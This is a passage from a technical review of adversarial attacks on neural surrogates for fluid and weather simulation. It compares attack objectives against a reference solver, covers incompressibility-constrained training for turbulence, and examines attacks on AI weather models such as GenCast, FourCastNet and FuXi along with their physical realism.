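Sun ran all three attacks on Burgers' equation, the Navier–Stokes equations and Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material. The table shows the average true error each attack reached under the smallest and largest limits on the size of the change. The units differ between problems, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

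| Problem | Limit on the change | Attack maximizing L1 | Attack maximizing L2 | Attack maximizing L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Burgers | 1 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy | 100 points | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| Darcy | 875 points | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Navier–Stokes | 8 | 65.0 | 59.6 | 126.8 |
| Navier–Stokes | 64 | 190.8 | 88.6 | 324.6 |

On Burgers' equation, raising the limit eightfold did not make the L1 and L2 attacks stronger. Another of Sun's comparisons shows that L1 can be misleading. On 50 Burgers inputs, the mean squared true error was 1.02 × 10⁻⁴ before any attack. The L1 attack lowered it to 0.96 × 10⁻⁴, so on average it made the network slightly more accurate. The L3 attack raised the error to 2.73 × 10⁻⁴.

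In the Navier–Stokes example, the error rose from 34.82 to 263.9 under an L3 attack, so a real change in the flow cannot explain the increase.

The solver's part of the gradient matters too. When Sun recomputed the solver's answer at every step but left its derivative out of the gradient, the Burgers error ended at 0.92 × 10⁻⁴, lower than with L1. A network trained on a solver's output tends to respond most strongly to the same input changes as the solver. If the search follows the network's gradient alone, it finds changes that move both outputs together. Subtracting the solver's gradient removes this shared response and leaves the finer, less smooth changes on which the two disagree.

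Using the solver's full gradient usually worked best, but at the largest Navier–Stokes limit, a variant that ignored part of the gradient reached a slightly higher average error (329.9 against 324.6).

An attack scored by true error can still produce unrealistic inputs. In the Darcy problem, the material's permeability is either 3 or 12 at each point of a grid, and the attack switches points from one value to the other. Every value stays allowed, as in the heat exchanger. But the training materials are made by thresholding a smooth random field, so equal values tend to form patches, while the attack can switch isolated points. The resulting pattern can be unlike any training example even though the solver's answer for it is correct.

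Computation time is the main obstacle to using L3. For Navier–Stokes, one step of the L3 attack took 7.2 seconds, compared with 0.4 for the L2 attack. Differential evolution uses only scores, so it would not need a solver gradient, but it would have to run the solver for every candidate. With Fluent, a single attack with 18,000 candidates would take at least 560 days. A faster approach would be to search with the network alone and then run the solver on the best few candidates. The Burgers results suggest that such a search could overlook the worst errors, because candidates that score well on L1 need not have a large true error.

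### The April follow-up

In April, *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026) tested two defences on Burgers' equation, on a grid of 64 points, rather than on the heat exchanger. This time the researchers used a solver, both to label new training examples and to measure error under attack against the solver's answer at the altered input (L3).

The restriction also differs. The attacker adds one smooth bump to the initial velocity and chooses its position and its height, which can be up to 0.3 in either direction. The bump covers about 20 grid points, so neighbouring values rise or fall together, which range limits do not require. The equation has a solution for every such starting state. The bump can be fairly large, up to 30–60% of a typical starting profile's peak.

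One defence searches for damaging bumps, solves the equation for similar inputs, adds the results to the training data and repeats. The other puts a small autoencoder in front of the network to filter its input. Each version of the network had a budget of 600 solver runs:

| Training | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth inputs only | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Random bumps added | 3.97% | 4.53% |
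| Filter, smooth inputs only | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Targeted bumps added | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Targeted bumps and filter | 1.21% | 0.83% |

The last row is suspicious because the error is lower under attack than without one. The attacker can choose a bump of height zero, so a search for the largest true error should never end below the error without an attack on the same inputs. Either the two columns come from different inputs, or the search was maximizing something other than true error. An attack that maximized the change in the prediction could produce this result, as Sun's L1 attack did. Roy and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. They used the same kind of attack for training and testing, so the improvement may not carry over to other attacks.

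The paper argues that the solver's answer for the attacked heat exchanger inputs would have stayed close to the original because the solution depends continuously on the input. Continuity alone doesn't guarantee a small change in the answer, and a 19% rise in inlet velocity is not a small change in the input. Running the solver on the attacked inputs would show how far its answer moves and how much of the 94.5% is true error. The paper names the heat exchanger as a natural next target for its defences.

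## Turbulent flow attacked with incompressible perturbations

The search on the heat exchanger lacked a joint constraint, but physics provides one for the velocities in a fluid. Water hardly compresses, so as much of it must flow into any small region as flows out, which ties the velocity at each point to the velocities around it. In *Staying on the Attractor*, Yilong Dai and colleagues searched for failures of a turbulence simulator using only changes that satisfy this constraint. They ran the reference solver from the states they found, added states from the simulator's own long predictions, and trained the simulator on the results. Its median time to failure rose from 21 steps to 721. They chose the new training states because real turbulence does not pass through them, so a search restricted to realistic states would exclude them.

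### The attractor and how a rollout leaves it

The flow fills a cube in which fluid that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite face. Random forcing stirs the largest eddies, which break up into smaller ones, and viscosity turns the motion of the smallest into heat. After a while, the forcing adds energy as fast, on average, as viscosity removes it. The attractor is the set of states the flow itself visits from then on.

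A pendulum also has an attractor if friction and a motor together keep it swinging 10° to either side. The attractor is the closed loop of positions and velocities that the bob repeats. A bob hanging still at the bottom satisfies the rod equations but is not on this loop.

The reference solver is a direct numerical simulation on a grid of 128³ points, which calculates the flow down to its smallest eddies. The simulator is a U-Net, a network that processes the grid at several resolutions. It takes the velocity and pressure at every point and predicts their values 0.05 turnover times later. A turnover time is roughly how long a large eddy takes to rotate once. The U-Net was trained on about 1,800 solver states, all on the attractor.

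Dai and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a rollout goes wrong:

- In a blow-up, the energy keeps growing.
- In a freeze, the network returns almost exactly what it received, so the flow stops moving while its energy still looks normal.
- In statistical drift, the flow keeps moving with a plausible total energy, but the energy is spread wrongly between large and small eddies.

They count a rollout as failed when its energy has changed by a factor of more than e² (about 7.4), or when it has moved by less than 3% per step for three steps in a row. For comparison, the solver's flow moves by 10–25% per step. Neither test detects drift.

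Chaos in the turbulent flow amplifies errors too slowly to explain the early failures. The gap between two solver runs that start 0.1% apart grows by a factor of e every 23 steps. At that rate, the network's typical error of 5% after one step would grow to only about 14% by the time the network blows up. Applying one solver step and one network step to the same small change reveals the cause. The numbers below are the factors by which each step multiplied the change.

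| Direction of the change | Solver | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Random (mostly small eddies) | 0.417 | 1.04 |
| The network's own typical error | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Worst direction found | 1.036 | 2.86 |

The solver's 1.036 is probably not the true maximum, since growth by a factor of e in 23 steps averages 4.4% a step, more than 3.6%. The network amplifies changes that the real flow damps or leaves the same size. Its worst direction is also nearly orthogonal to the solver's. The cosine of the angle between them never exceeded 0.004, and two unrelated directions in a million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.001. So a search for the changes that most affect real turbulence would not find the ones that most affect the network.

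### Removing the compressible part of a change

To keep a change incompressible, the attack uses constraint projection. The calculation is easiest one wave at a time. Any velocity field in the cube is a sum of waves,

u(x) = Σ û(k) exp(i k·x),

where the wavevector k gives the direction in which a wave varies and how many times it does so, and û(k) gives the direction and size of the velocity. Incompressibility means that the divergence of u, the net outflow from each point, is zero. For one wave, the divergence is i(k·û) exp(i k·x), which vanishes everywhere only if k·û = 0. The fluid has to move at right angles to the direction in which the wave varies.

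The part of û that breaks this rule is the part along k, which is k(k·û)/|k|². Subtracting it gives the projection

Pû = û − k(k·û)/|k|².

Pû is an allowed velocity because k·Pû = k·û − |k|²(k·û)/|k|² = 0. It is also the closest one to û. The part removed from û is at right angles to every allowed velocity, so by Pythagoras, moving from Pû to any other allowed velocity increases the distance from û. Different waves are also at right angles to each other, so projecting each wave separately gives the closest incompressible field overall.

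If k = (1, 1) and û = (1, 0), then k·û = 1 and |k|² = 2, so the projection removes (0.5, 0.5) and leaves (0.5, −0.5). The original wave pushes fluid left and right in diagonal bands, so the fluid piles up in some places and thins out in others. After the projection, the fluid only slides along the bands, and the wave has half its original energy.

The attack also removes the finest waves, a step called dealiasing. Along a line of 128 grid points, a wave with 120 oscillations has the same values as one with 8 running the other way. The fluid equations multiply velocities together, which adds their oscillation counts, so the product of two waves with 60 oscillations each would appear as a false large eddy. The usual remedy is to delete every wave with more than two-thirds of the oscillations of the finest wave the grid can hold, here more than 42. Two surviving waves can then produce at most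 84 oscillations, which have the same grid values as 44 and are also deleted.

These constraints still leave the attacker many ways to perturb the flow. The projection removes one of the three velocity directions for each wave. If the cutoff of 42 applies along each axis, about 1.2 million of the velocity field's 6.3 million degrees of freedom remain, compared with one for the heating profiles in the heat exchanger.

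### The attack

The search starts from a training state x and goes as follows:

1. Add a small change δ.
2. Calculate how one of three objectives varies with δ, and take a step of size 0.1 in the direction that improves it.
3. Dealias δ and remove its compressible part, wave by wave.
4. Rescale δ to exactly 5% of the norm of x, which is about the network's own error after one step. Rescaling multiplies every wave by the same number, so k·û stays at zero.
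5. Repeat thirty times.

Each objective goes with a way of failing. Write f for the network's prediction of the next state:

- The freeze objective minimizes ||f(x + δ) − (x + δ)||, the distance the network moves the flow.
- The amplification objective maximizes ||g(x + δ) − g(x)|| / ||δ||, where g(x) = f(x) − x is the predicted change. It looks for places where a small difference in the input makes a large difference to that change.
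- The physics objective looks for predictions that are compressible or in which the total energy jumps.

None of these is the true error, and none needs the solver. Dai and colleagues ran the solver only afterwards, once for each state found, to compute what the flow would really do next. They cite an audit by Chen, Cao and Zhang, *Adversarial vulnerability of machine-learning surrogates for computational fluid dynamics* (2026), who judged ordinary adversarial training impractical for such simulators because it would need so many solver runs. Chen, Cao and Zhang also found two common kinds of network fragile on three two-dimensional flows. For Dai and colleagues, finding and labelling all the new states took about as long as two of the 48 passes through the training data.

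They also tried an attack that did maximize the true one-step error, using about thirty solver calls per state. A network trained on 66 of the resulting states lasted 45 steps, against 76 for one trained on 66 states from the three objectives together. These results don't establish that true error is the worse target, because each figure comes from a single training run and the attack used only part of the solver's information. It recomputed the solver's answer at every attack step but ignored how that answer varies with the input, an omission that had badly weakened Sun's attack on Burgers' equation.

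Incompressibility is a suitable constraint for this flow, but there is no reason to expect any single constraint to suit every field. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation*, found that small structured changes destabilized networks in all five scientific fields they examined, including fluid dynamics, and that the pattern of failure differed between fields.

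### States the solver accepts and states the flow visits

Dai and colleagues call a state solver-compatible if the solver can start from it, which requires only that the state be dealiased and incompressible. They call a state admissible if the flow could be in it. The pendulum hanging still at the bottom is solver-compatible but not admissible, because a simulation can start there but the steadily swinging pendulum is never in that state.

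The attacked states are solver-compatible by construction. Nothing in the search makes them admissible, and the aim was to leave the attractor. Whether they count as realizable depends on how strictly one reads the word. An incompressible fluid could have such a velocity field for an instant, if someone could set it up. Forcing that stirs only the largest eddies would not produce it. (Other systems impose further conditions, such as the balance between wind and pressure in the atmosphere.)

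States from the learned simulator's own rollouts are not exactly incompressible, so the solver can't start from them until they are projected. The researchers discarded states with velocities too high for the solver even at a reduced time step. For the rest, they used the raw state as the training input and the solver's run from the projected state as the target, so that the network would also learn to correct the compressible part.

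### Training on states off the attractor

They call the method off-attractor supervision. It pairs each displaced state with its own future, which the solver computes. Older methods displace the input but keep the original state's future as the training target. The most common one adds random noise during training, and in 2022 *Adversarial Noise Injection for Learned Turbulence Simulations* proposed making that noise adversarial.

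Based on the amplification factors, one step of the real flow removes 58% of a random disturbance, so the original future is a fair approximation. But 94% of an error of the kind the network makes should remain after one step. The older approach of training the network to predict the original future then wrongly teaches it that the flow corrects such errors by itself.

The final training set had 242 of these displaced states. Of these, 132 came from rollouts of 4 to 32 steps, 66 came from the attacks, and 44 were "probes", which are training states pushed along directions that the solver amplifies or damps. The table compares the result with other methods on the same network, using medians over three starting states. Enstrophy measures how much the fluid spins and is sensitive to small eddies.

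| Training method | Steps to failure | Enstrophy relative to the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-step training | 21 | 932× |
| Noise injection | 29 | 576× |
| Training on four-step rollouts | 89 | 32.6× |
| Cleaning up each prediction | 88 | 17.7× |
| Off-attractor supervision | 721 | 7.4× |

More data alone does not explain the gain. Another network, trained on the same schedule with a similar number of new solver states from the attractor, failed after 47 steps.

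They also removed each kind of state in turn. Below, "energy fails" is the step at which the energy leaves its allowed band, and "first failure" is the step at which either that or freezing first occurs.

| Displaced states used | Energy fails | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 13 |
| Rollouts only | 674 | 86 (freeze) |
| Attacks only | 76 | 76 |
| Probes only | 18 | 18 |
| Rollouts and attacks | 377 | 139 (freeze) |
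| Rollouts and probes | 396 | 396 |
| Attacks and probes | 54 | 54 |
| All three | 721 | 721 |

(The baseline appears as 13 here because this is one training run, while 21 is the median of three.)

There is strong evidence that the rollout states help. Without them, the network failed at step 54 both in the main experiment and in a separate set of experiments where every version started from the same baseline. The evidence for the attack states is weaker. Leaving them out cut the time to failure from 721 steps to 396 in the main experiment, but in the separate set, the version without them lasted 636 steps and the full version lasted 173. Five repeats of the full version in that set ranged from 173 to 617 steps, so the researchers treat the difference as unresolved.

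The 5% limit is one likely reason attacks do less than rollouts. It matches the network's error after a single step, but by step 15 the baseline's error is three and a half times the size of the flow itself. Most states in a failing rollout are therefore far outside the region the attack can search. Going further out is not always better, though. When the researchers added rollout states from steps 64 and 96, freezing returned, and the first failure came at step 635.

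### Why a search on the attractor would miss these failures

To test whether the baseline fails because its predictions gradually become compressible, Dai and colleagues projected each output onto incompressible flow before feeding it back in. This delayed failure by only one step, from step 13 to step 14. The rollout was leaving the attractor through states that satisfy the constraint, so enforcing incompressibility is not enough to keep a simulator there. This helps an adversarial search, because a search limited to incompressible perturbations can still reach the kind of state on which the simulator fails.

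A search confined to the attractor, for instance by a generative prior trained on solver runs, would miss the amplification by 2.86 if it scored one-step error. It could try only states that resemble the training data, where the baseline is typically wrong by about 5%, whereas the amplification occurs when the network is given a state displaced from the attractor. One-step accuracy also ranks the networks in the wrong order, since the version that lasted 721 steps had 1.7 times the baseline's one-step loss on held-out solver data.

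A rollout reaches such states on its own, because each prediction is slightly wrong and is the starting point for the next. The (1 − ε)ⁿ guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe treats each step as either right or wrong. A neural simulator of turbulence is a little wrong at every step, so a bound on its error at real states does not directly limit its error at the second step.

These states are not reachable in the sense used for the pendulum, since no sequence of actions takes the real fluid there. But anyone who uses a long rollout to choose between actions depends on how the simulator behaves in them. The search should therefore restrict only the starting state, let the simulator run freely from there, and score the whole rollout. Shi and colleagues similarly restricted only the starting conditions and opening actions. Such a search would hardly need an adversary to find failures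 in the baseline, because all three test rollouts failed between steps 12 and 15.

The experiment shows that training on displaced states can greatly delay failure, but it doesn't certify the simulator, because the failure times come from only three starting states and a fourth could fail much sooner. The strongest sign that the improvement is general is the fall in the network's worst-direction amplification to 1.01. Across seven versions of the network, lower amplification went with later failure (a rank correlation of −0.93), and every version above 2 failed within 76 steps, but the researchers call seven points too few to establish a law. A search for the worst direction can also miss it, as the solver's figure suggests.

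The surviving rollouts are also inaccurate. Their enstrophy is more than seven times too high, and the trained network still multiplies the size of small random disturbances by 1.01, while the solver multiplies it by 0.417. On a Fourier neural operator, which works on waves instead of grid points, the same method raised the time to failure only from 17 steps to 35, and the network still froze.

All of these tests used a periodic cube at low turbulence. Platenburg, Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues (2026), in *TURTLES*, simulated the turbulent wake behind a cylinder and found that rollouts of leading neural operators became unstable there too and lost small-scale energy. The attack would be harder to apply to this flow because the wave-by-wave projection needs a regular periodic grid and their mesh is irregular. Removing the compressible part would instead mean solving another equation at every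 step of the search.

### Pointwise and band-limited changes

Another way to make changes look more physical is to require them to be smooth. *StablePDENet* uses two kinds of input set, one without this requirement and one with it. The pointwise set allows every sampled value of the input to change by up to ε, independently of its neighbours. The band-limited set allows only

δ(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + … + β_Kφ_K(x),

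a sum of K chosen smooth waves φ, whose coefficients β together may be no larger than ε times the coefficients of the original input. The restriction to K waves makes the change smooth, and the limit on size does not.

Huang and colleagues, who developed the method, describe the pointwise set as a conservative stress test that is not meant to represent smooth measurement noise. They used it for the heat, Poisson and Burgers equations, and ten sine waves for the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady vibration. The table gives average errors at ε = 0.05, measured against recomputed solutions, for an ordinary network and one trained with their method.

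| Equation | Allowed change | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | StablePDENet, no attack | StablePDENet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | pointwise | 1.2% | 54% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Poisson | pointwise | 6.6% | 791% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Burgers | pointwise | 6.4% | 43% | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| Helmholtz | band-limited | 32.6% | 34.7% | 6.5% | 6.1% |

The pointwise attacks did enormous damage to the ordinary network, and the band-limited attack did almost none. Smoothness may not explain this difference, because the equation and the meaning of ε also changed, and the training data differed even more. The Helmholtz network takes ten wave coefficients as input and trained on random combinations of the same ten waves, so the attack could only produce new combinations of them. The Poisson network trained on cubic polynomials, each determined by four numbers, but the attack could alter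 100 sampled values separately, so nearly every change it could make was unlike anything in the training data.

The Poisson failures are nevertheless real errors. The equation −u″ = f gives the steady temperature u along a rod with heat source f, and it has a solution for jagged sources as well as smooth ones. A source sin(nπx) produces the solution sin(nπx)/(nπ)², so a ripple with n = 50 changes the solution 2,500 times less than one with n = 1. Training only on cubics does not teach a network to smooth out jagged changes this way, and under attack the network's output moved more than a thousand times as far as the true solution did.

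The same formula shows a weakness in the training search, which avoids running a solver by maximizing the residual, the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation. For Poisson, a residual with n = 50 implies 2,500 times less error than an equally large residual with n = 1, so the search may find large residuals that correspond to little error.

The low errors in the last column also need careful interpretation. Huang and colleagues designed each test perturbation to damage the ordinary network, then applied it to the network trained with their method. The comparison is fair because both networks received identical inputs, but an attack aimed at the second network could do more harm. Huang and colleagues say their analysis provides no global stability certificate.

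For turbulence, a tighter band limit would probably exclude the fine disturbances that the networks handle badly. Dealiasing already imposes a loose limit, keeping waves of up to 42 oscillations. Allowing only the ten or so largest waves would make the attacked states look more natural, since large eddies hold most of the energy. But in the networks that blew up early, Dai and colleagues saw errors first appear as fine structure at the scale of the grid, while the large eddies still looked right. At the measured rates, ten steps of the real flow would shrink a random fine disturbance to about 0.02% of its size, while ten steps of the baseline network would enlarge it by half. A search limited to large, smooth changes could not start from such a disturbance, nor could a search limited to the smooth bumps that Roy and colleagues used on Burgers' equation.

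## Weather models and the realism of perturbed initial conditions

An AI weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and repeatedly predicts the next state. The estimate is never exact, so a search for failures can be restricted to starting states that the observations do not rule out. Research groups define this restriction in very different ways. Some limit only the size of the change to the estimate, while others also limit where it occurs, how smooth it is or how much energy it carries. Few of these rules preserve the physical relationships between wind, pressure and temperature.

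### Small, sparse and smooth changes

Zhang and colleagues used the loosest rule. They shifted the inputs to FourCastNet by about 5%, each in the direction that increased the error. This produced strange wind patterns in the forecast, whereas random shifts of the same size did little harm. The rule does not link a change at one point to changes at neighboring points, or a change in wind to a change in pressure.

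Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, a Google model that produces each forecast by gradually removing noise from a random field. They altered its input, the two most recent states of the atmosphere, to make it forecast extreme weather in a chosen city two days later. For each variable, the changes had to average zero over the globe, and their standard deviation could be at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error (the typical error of a short-range forecast). This limit represents what someone could do with one compromised satellite. About 100 satellites feed the European weather centre's forecasts, so an average one accounts for roughly 1% of the observation error, and the researchers chose a lower figure to be cautious.

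The paper's abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the algorithm doesn't limit how many values it changes. The 0.1% seems to refer to the size of the changes, since perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.08% of the background error were enough, on average, to produce an extreme wind or temperature forecast.

The limit applies to all 65,160 grid points together, so the search can concentrate its changes in one place. The value at a single point could change by up to 0.25% × √65,160, or 64% of the background error's standard deviation. That is an ordinary forecast error, so each value remains plausible on its own.

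Imgrund and colleagues also estimated how often a statistical test would detect the attack. The test compares the variance of the errors with its expected value, which they assumed the defender knows exactly. It detected about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rainfall. These low rates are evidence that the changes are small, but not that they are realistic. Noise at 0.25% of the standard deviation raises the variance by only 0.0006%, while a variance calculated from five million independent values varies by about 0.06% by chance. The test would therefore miss almost any pattern this small, even one the atmosphere could never produce.

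Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, did restrict the pattern. Their method, WAAPO, pushes FourCastNet's forecast towards a false target under four conditions:

- Only chosen variables may change. In the experiments, this was the temperature two metres above the ground.
- Changes may be confined to a chosen region.
- The search pays a penalty if neighbouring points differ more than they do in an average forecast.
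- It pays another penalty for values above the maximum in a five-day forecast.

The region in their test covers South America and spans 50° of longitude and 75° of latitude, so "local" is a generous description.

The changes are also larger than their reported overall sizes suggest, because WAAPO alters one variable, while the random noise used for comparison covers all 20 variables at every grid point. Arif and colleagues report that the global temperature change is 0.565 times the overall size of random noise that FourCastNet tolerates, and the regional change is 0.105 times that size. Per altered value, the change is about 2.5 times as large as the noise in the global case and twice as large in the regional one. If these sizes are in the network's normalized units, where one unit of temperature is roughly 20°C, a typical altered value moved by more than 10°C.

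Neither team ran a physics-based model from its altered states, so the published results cannot distinguish the network's errors from changes that the real atmosphere would also amplify.

### Balance between wind and pressure

Outside the tropics, large-scale winds blow nearly parallel to lines of equal pressure. The pressure difference pushes air from high to low pressure, and the Earth's rotation deflects the moving air sideways. The two effects cancel when

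f v = (1/ρ) Δp/Δx,

where v is the wind speed, ρ the air density, and Δp/Δx the change in pressure with distance. The factor f is twice the Earth's rotation rate multiplied by the sine of the latitude, or about 0.0001 per second at 45°. This is the geostrophic relation. A pressure gradient of 1 hPa per 100 km is 0.001 pascals per metre, and dividing it by a density of 1.2 kg/m³ and by f gives a wind of about 8 m/s.

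If an attack adds that pressure gradient without changing the wind, the unopposed force speeds up the air by about 3 m/s in the first hour. The air overshoots, and the disturbance sets off gravity waves, in which gravity pulls displaced air back towards its original level. The waves carry away much of the imbalance within a day or so. If the disturbance is much narrower than about 1,000 km, the pressure mostly adjusts to the wind, so little of the attack's pressure change survives.

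An unbalanced state violates no law of physics. Air can have any combination of wind and pressure for an instant, and a physics-based model can start from any such combination. In the terms Dai and colleagues used for turbulence, an unbalanced state is solver-compatible but not admissible, because the large-scale atmosphere hardly ever reaches it.

Imgrund and colleagues required the perturbations to each variable to have zero mean and a small standard deviation, but applying these limits to each variable separately does not ensure balance between variables. However, the perturbations are hundreds of times smaller than an ordinary forecast error, so they can hardly make the initial state less balanced than it already was.

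WAAPO's changes are large enough for the problem to matter. Arif and colleagues note that surface wind and pressure are correlated with temperature, and they present it as a success that the attack leaves both unchanged. This makes the state less physical, although it gives an inspector fewer altered fields to notice. Air expands as it warms. If the lowest 1.5 km of the atmosphere warmed by 10°C, that layer would become about 50 m thicker, and the heights of the pressure levels, which FourCastNet also takes as inputs, would have to change. Even a smooth patch of warm air is unbalanced without matching changes in wind and pressure.

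Constraint projection, which kept the flow incompressible in the turbulence attack, is harder to apply here because atmospheric balance is only approximate. Forcing every state to satisfy the geostrophic relation exactly would remove real features such as surface winds slowed by friction, and the relation breaks down at the equator, where the Coriolis parameter f is zero.

It is also unclear how AI weather models handle imbalance. Models that move forward in steps of 6 or 24 hours skip most of the adjustment back to balance. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) started Huawei's Pangu-Weather in an unbalanced state, and the initial outward flow gave way to rotating flow, as theory predicts. The network had evidently learned something about the adjustment. However, a disturbance designed by hand is a milder test than one that a search picked for its effect on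 the network.

### How data assimilation treats a false reading

A weather centre produces its starting state by data assimilation, which combines new observations with a short-range forecast called the background. In its standard form, the procedure finds the state x that minimizes

(x − b)ᵀB⁻¹(x − b) + (y − Hx)ᵀR⁻¹(y − Hx),

where b is the background, y contains the observations, and H calculates what the instruments would read in state x. The matrices B and R describe the expected errors of the background and the observations. B also contains correlations between variables: a forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place gets both the pressure and the wind wrong, in matching ways.

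Suppose the background's typical errors are 0.1 hPa per 100 km in the pressure gradient and 0.8 m/s in the wind, with a correlation of 0.9. Someone tampers with pressure sensors so that the measured gradient is 0.1 hPa per 100 km too high. If the sensors are normally as accurate as the background, assimilation adds half of the false gradient to the background. It also shifts the wind by 0.36 m/s, which is 90% of what balance requires for that half, so most of the imbalance is gone before the forecast starts. Weather centres often filter out the remaining fast oscillations, because imbalance can contaminate a physics-based forecast in ways that are hard to correct later.

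Both attacks edit the gridded state after assimilation. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that a real intruder would have to alter the observations instead, and argue that their limit is strict enough to make up for this. That seems reasonable for the size of the change, but there may be no set of false readings that would produce the required pattern. A more realistic search would alter y, run the assimilation and score the resulting forecast. They point out that this would become easier with AI systems that take raw observations as input, since an attacker could trace gradients back to individual readings.

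### Optimal perturbations

Meteorologists were looking for the changes to a starting state that most damage a forecast long before AI weather models existed. They use these changes to decide where extra observations would help most and to build ensembles, which are sets of forecasts started from slightly different states.

Singular vectors became part of ensemble forecasting in the 1990s. If a matrix M turns a small initial change δ into the resulting change in the forecast, the leading singular vector is the δ that maximizes ‖Mδ‖/‖δ‖. The traditional calculation needs a linearized version of the forecast model and an adjoint, a companion program that traces sensitivities backwards. Both take a great deal of work to maintain. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, describe a method that needs only ordinary forecasts:

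1. Add random noise to the starting state and run the forecast.
2. Subtract the unperturbed forecast to find out what the noise became.
3. Remove any part of the result that lies along directions already tried. Rescale what is left and use it as the next perturbation.
4. After m rounds, calculate the singular vectors of a small m × m matrix that summarizes the runs, and convert them back into weather patterns.

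With the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather, this turned noise into large-scale patterns that depended on the day's weather and grew from the start of the forecast. Random noise often does not grow at first, so a few test runs with added noise can make a forecast look more stable than it is.

The answer depends on which norm ‖δ‖ is. An energy norm adds up the squared changes in wind, temperature and pressure, weighted to convert them into energy. An analysis-error norm uses δᵀA⁻¹δ, where A is the covariance matrix of the errors in the assimilated state. The table shows the effect of correlated errors, again taking 0.9 as the correlation between errors in the pressure gradient and in the wind. One unit is a typical error in each variable, and equal changes in both are balanced.

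| Change in pressure gradient | Change in wind | Squared size, ignoring correlation | Squared size, with correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.05 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 20 |

Changing the pressure alone uses half as much of the search's budget as a balanced change if the correlation is left out, and five times as much if it is included. The energy norm has no terms linking wind to pressure, so it doesn't exclude unbalanced changes. In a physics-based model, the search tends to avoid them because gravity waves disperse the imbalance before the forecast is scored. A network offers that protection only if it has learned to disperse the imbalance too. The correlations in the analysis-error norm are estimated from past errors, so this norm can rule out an unusual but real combination, much as a generative prior can.

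Singular vectors assume that changes stay small enough to grow in proportion to their initial size. In 2003, Mu Mu and colleagues dropped this assumption with the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP), which solves

max ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where F is now the whole forecast. This is the objective of the heat exchanger attacks (L1), so a large value need not mean a large true error.

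Forecasters have begun to combine these methods with AI models. *A Synergistic Approach* (2026) uses several orthogonal CNOPs to start ensembles of cyclone forecasts with FuXi, another AI weather model. The choice of perturbation may matter less for ensembles than for attacks. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) compared four kinds of perturbation on events such as China's August 2022 heatwave and found that simple random noise was among the best. An ensemble needs a realistic spread of outcomes, but an adversarial search looks for a single bad one, which random noise is unlikely to find.

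### The same perturbations in a physics-based model

Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, carried out the check missing from the two attacks. They calculated CNOPs for 12 cyclones in FuXi, then added the same changes to the starting states of WRF, a physics-based model. They restricted the search in several ways:

- The energy norm could be at most 0.4 m²/s², about the size of the error in an assimilated state. That is equivalent to an average wind change of 0.9 m/s or a temperature change of about 0.5°C.
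- Only wind and temperature above the lowest 800 m or so could change. The researchers left out moisture because AI models still handle it poorly.
- Changes had to lie within a region covering most of the western North Pacific and much of East Asia.
- The search removed features smaller than about 200 km from the gradient.

It then took 200 gradient steps to maximize the change in a 10° by 10° box around the cyclone five days later.

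For Typhoon Chanthu, the resulting change moved the predicted track more than 1,400 km in both models, sending the storm west towards southern China instead of north. It did so partly by weakening a low-pressure trough more than 2,000 km from the storm. Across the 12 cyclones, the CNOPs grew more in both models than random noise or typical forecast errors did.

This is good evidence that FuXi has learned which disturbances matter to a cyclone. The 1,400 km should not count as FuXi's error, because WRF's forecast moved by about as much. A search for FuXi's errors would have to maximize true error, with WRF as the reference solver. Pu and colleagues conclude that the perturbations are physically optimal, which goes beyond what they tested. They compared each CNOP with a few alternatives in WRF but did not run the search there, so a different perturbation might grow faster in WRF.

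This agreement contrasts with the turbulence experiment, where the network's worst direction was nearly at right angles to the solver's. The 200 km filter may partly explain the difference, because it removes the kind of fine structure in which the turbulence networks first went wrong. The five-day forecast may also contribute, because it gives large weather systems time to dominate the result. The restrictions that made the perturbations realistic may therefore also have kept the search from finding FuXi's own failures.

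The experiment also gives a rough way to assess the attack on GenCast. When Pu and colleagues reduced the energy limit from 0.4 to 0.1, which halves the size of the changes, Chanthu's displacement fell below 400 km. Imgrund and colleagues allowed changes 400 times smaller than the background error, with about 160,000 times less energy, and still moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans in two and a half days. The storms and models differ, and the GenCast attack could change initial conditions across the whole globe. Even so, the real atmosphere seems unlikely to be that sensitive, so the attack probably exploits errors in the network.

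Imgrund and colleagues discuss a defence that checks every extreme event the AI model predicts against a physics-based forecast. They reject this as a complete solution because it would miss events that an attacker had hidden, and because the AI model could be right when the two disagree. Neither objection applies to researchers who know which states they altered, because they can run the physics-based model from both the original and the altered state and compare the two forecasts.

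### Starting states optimized for a heatwave

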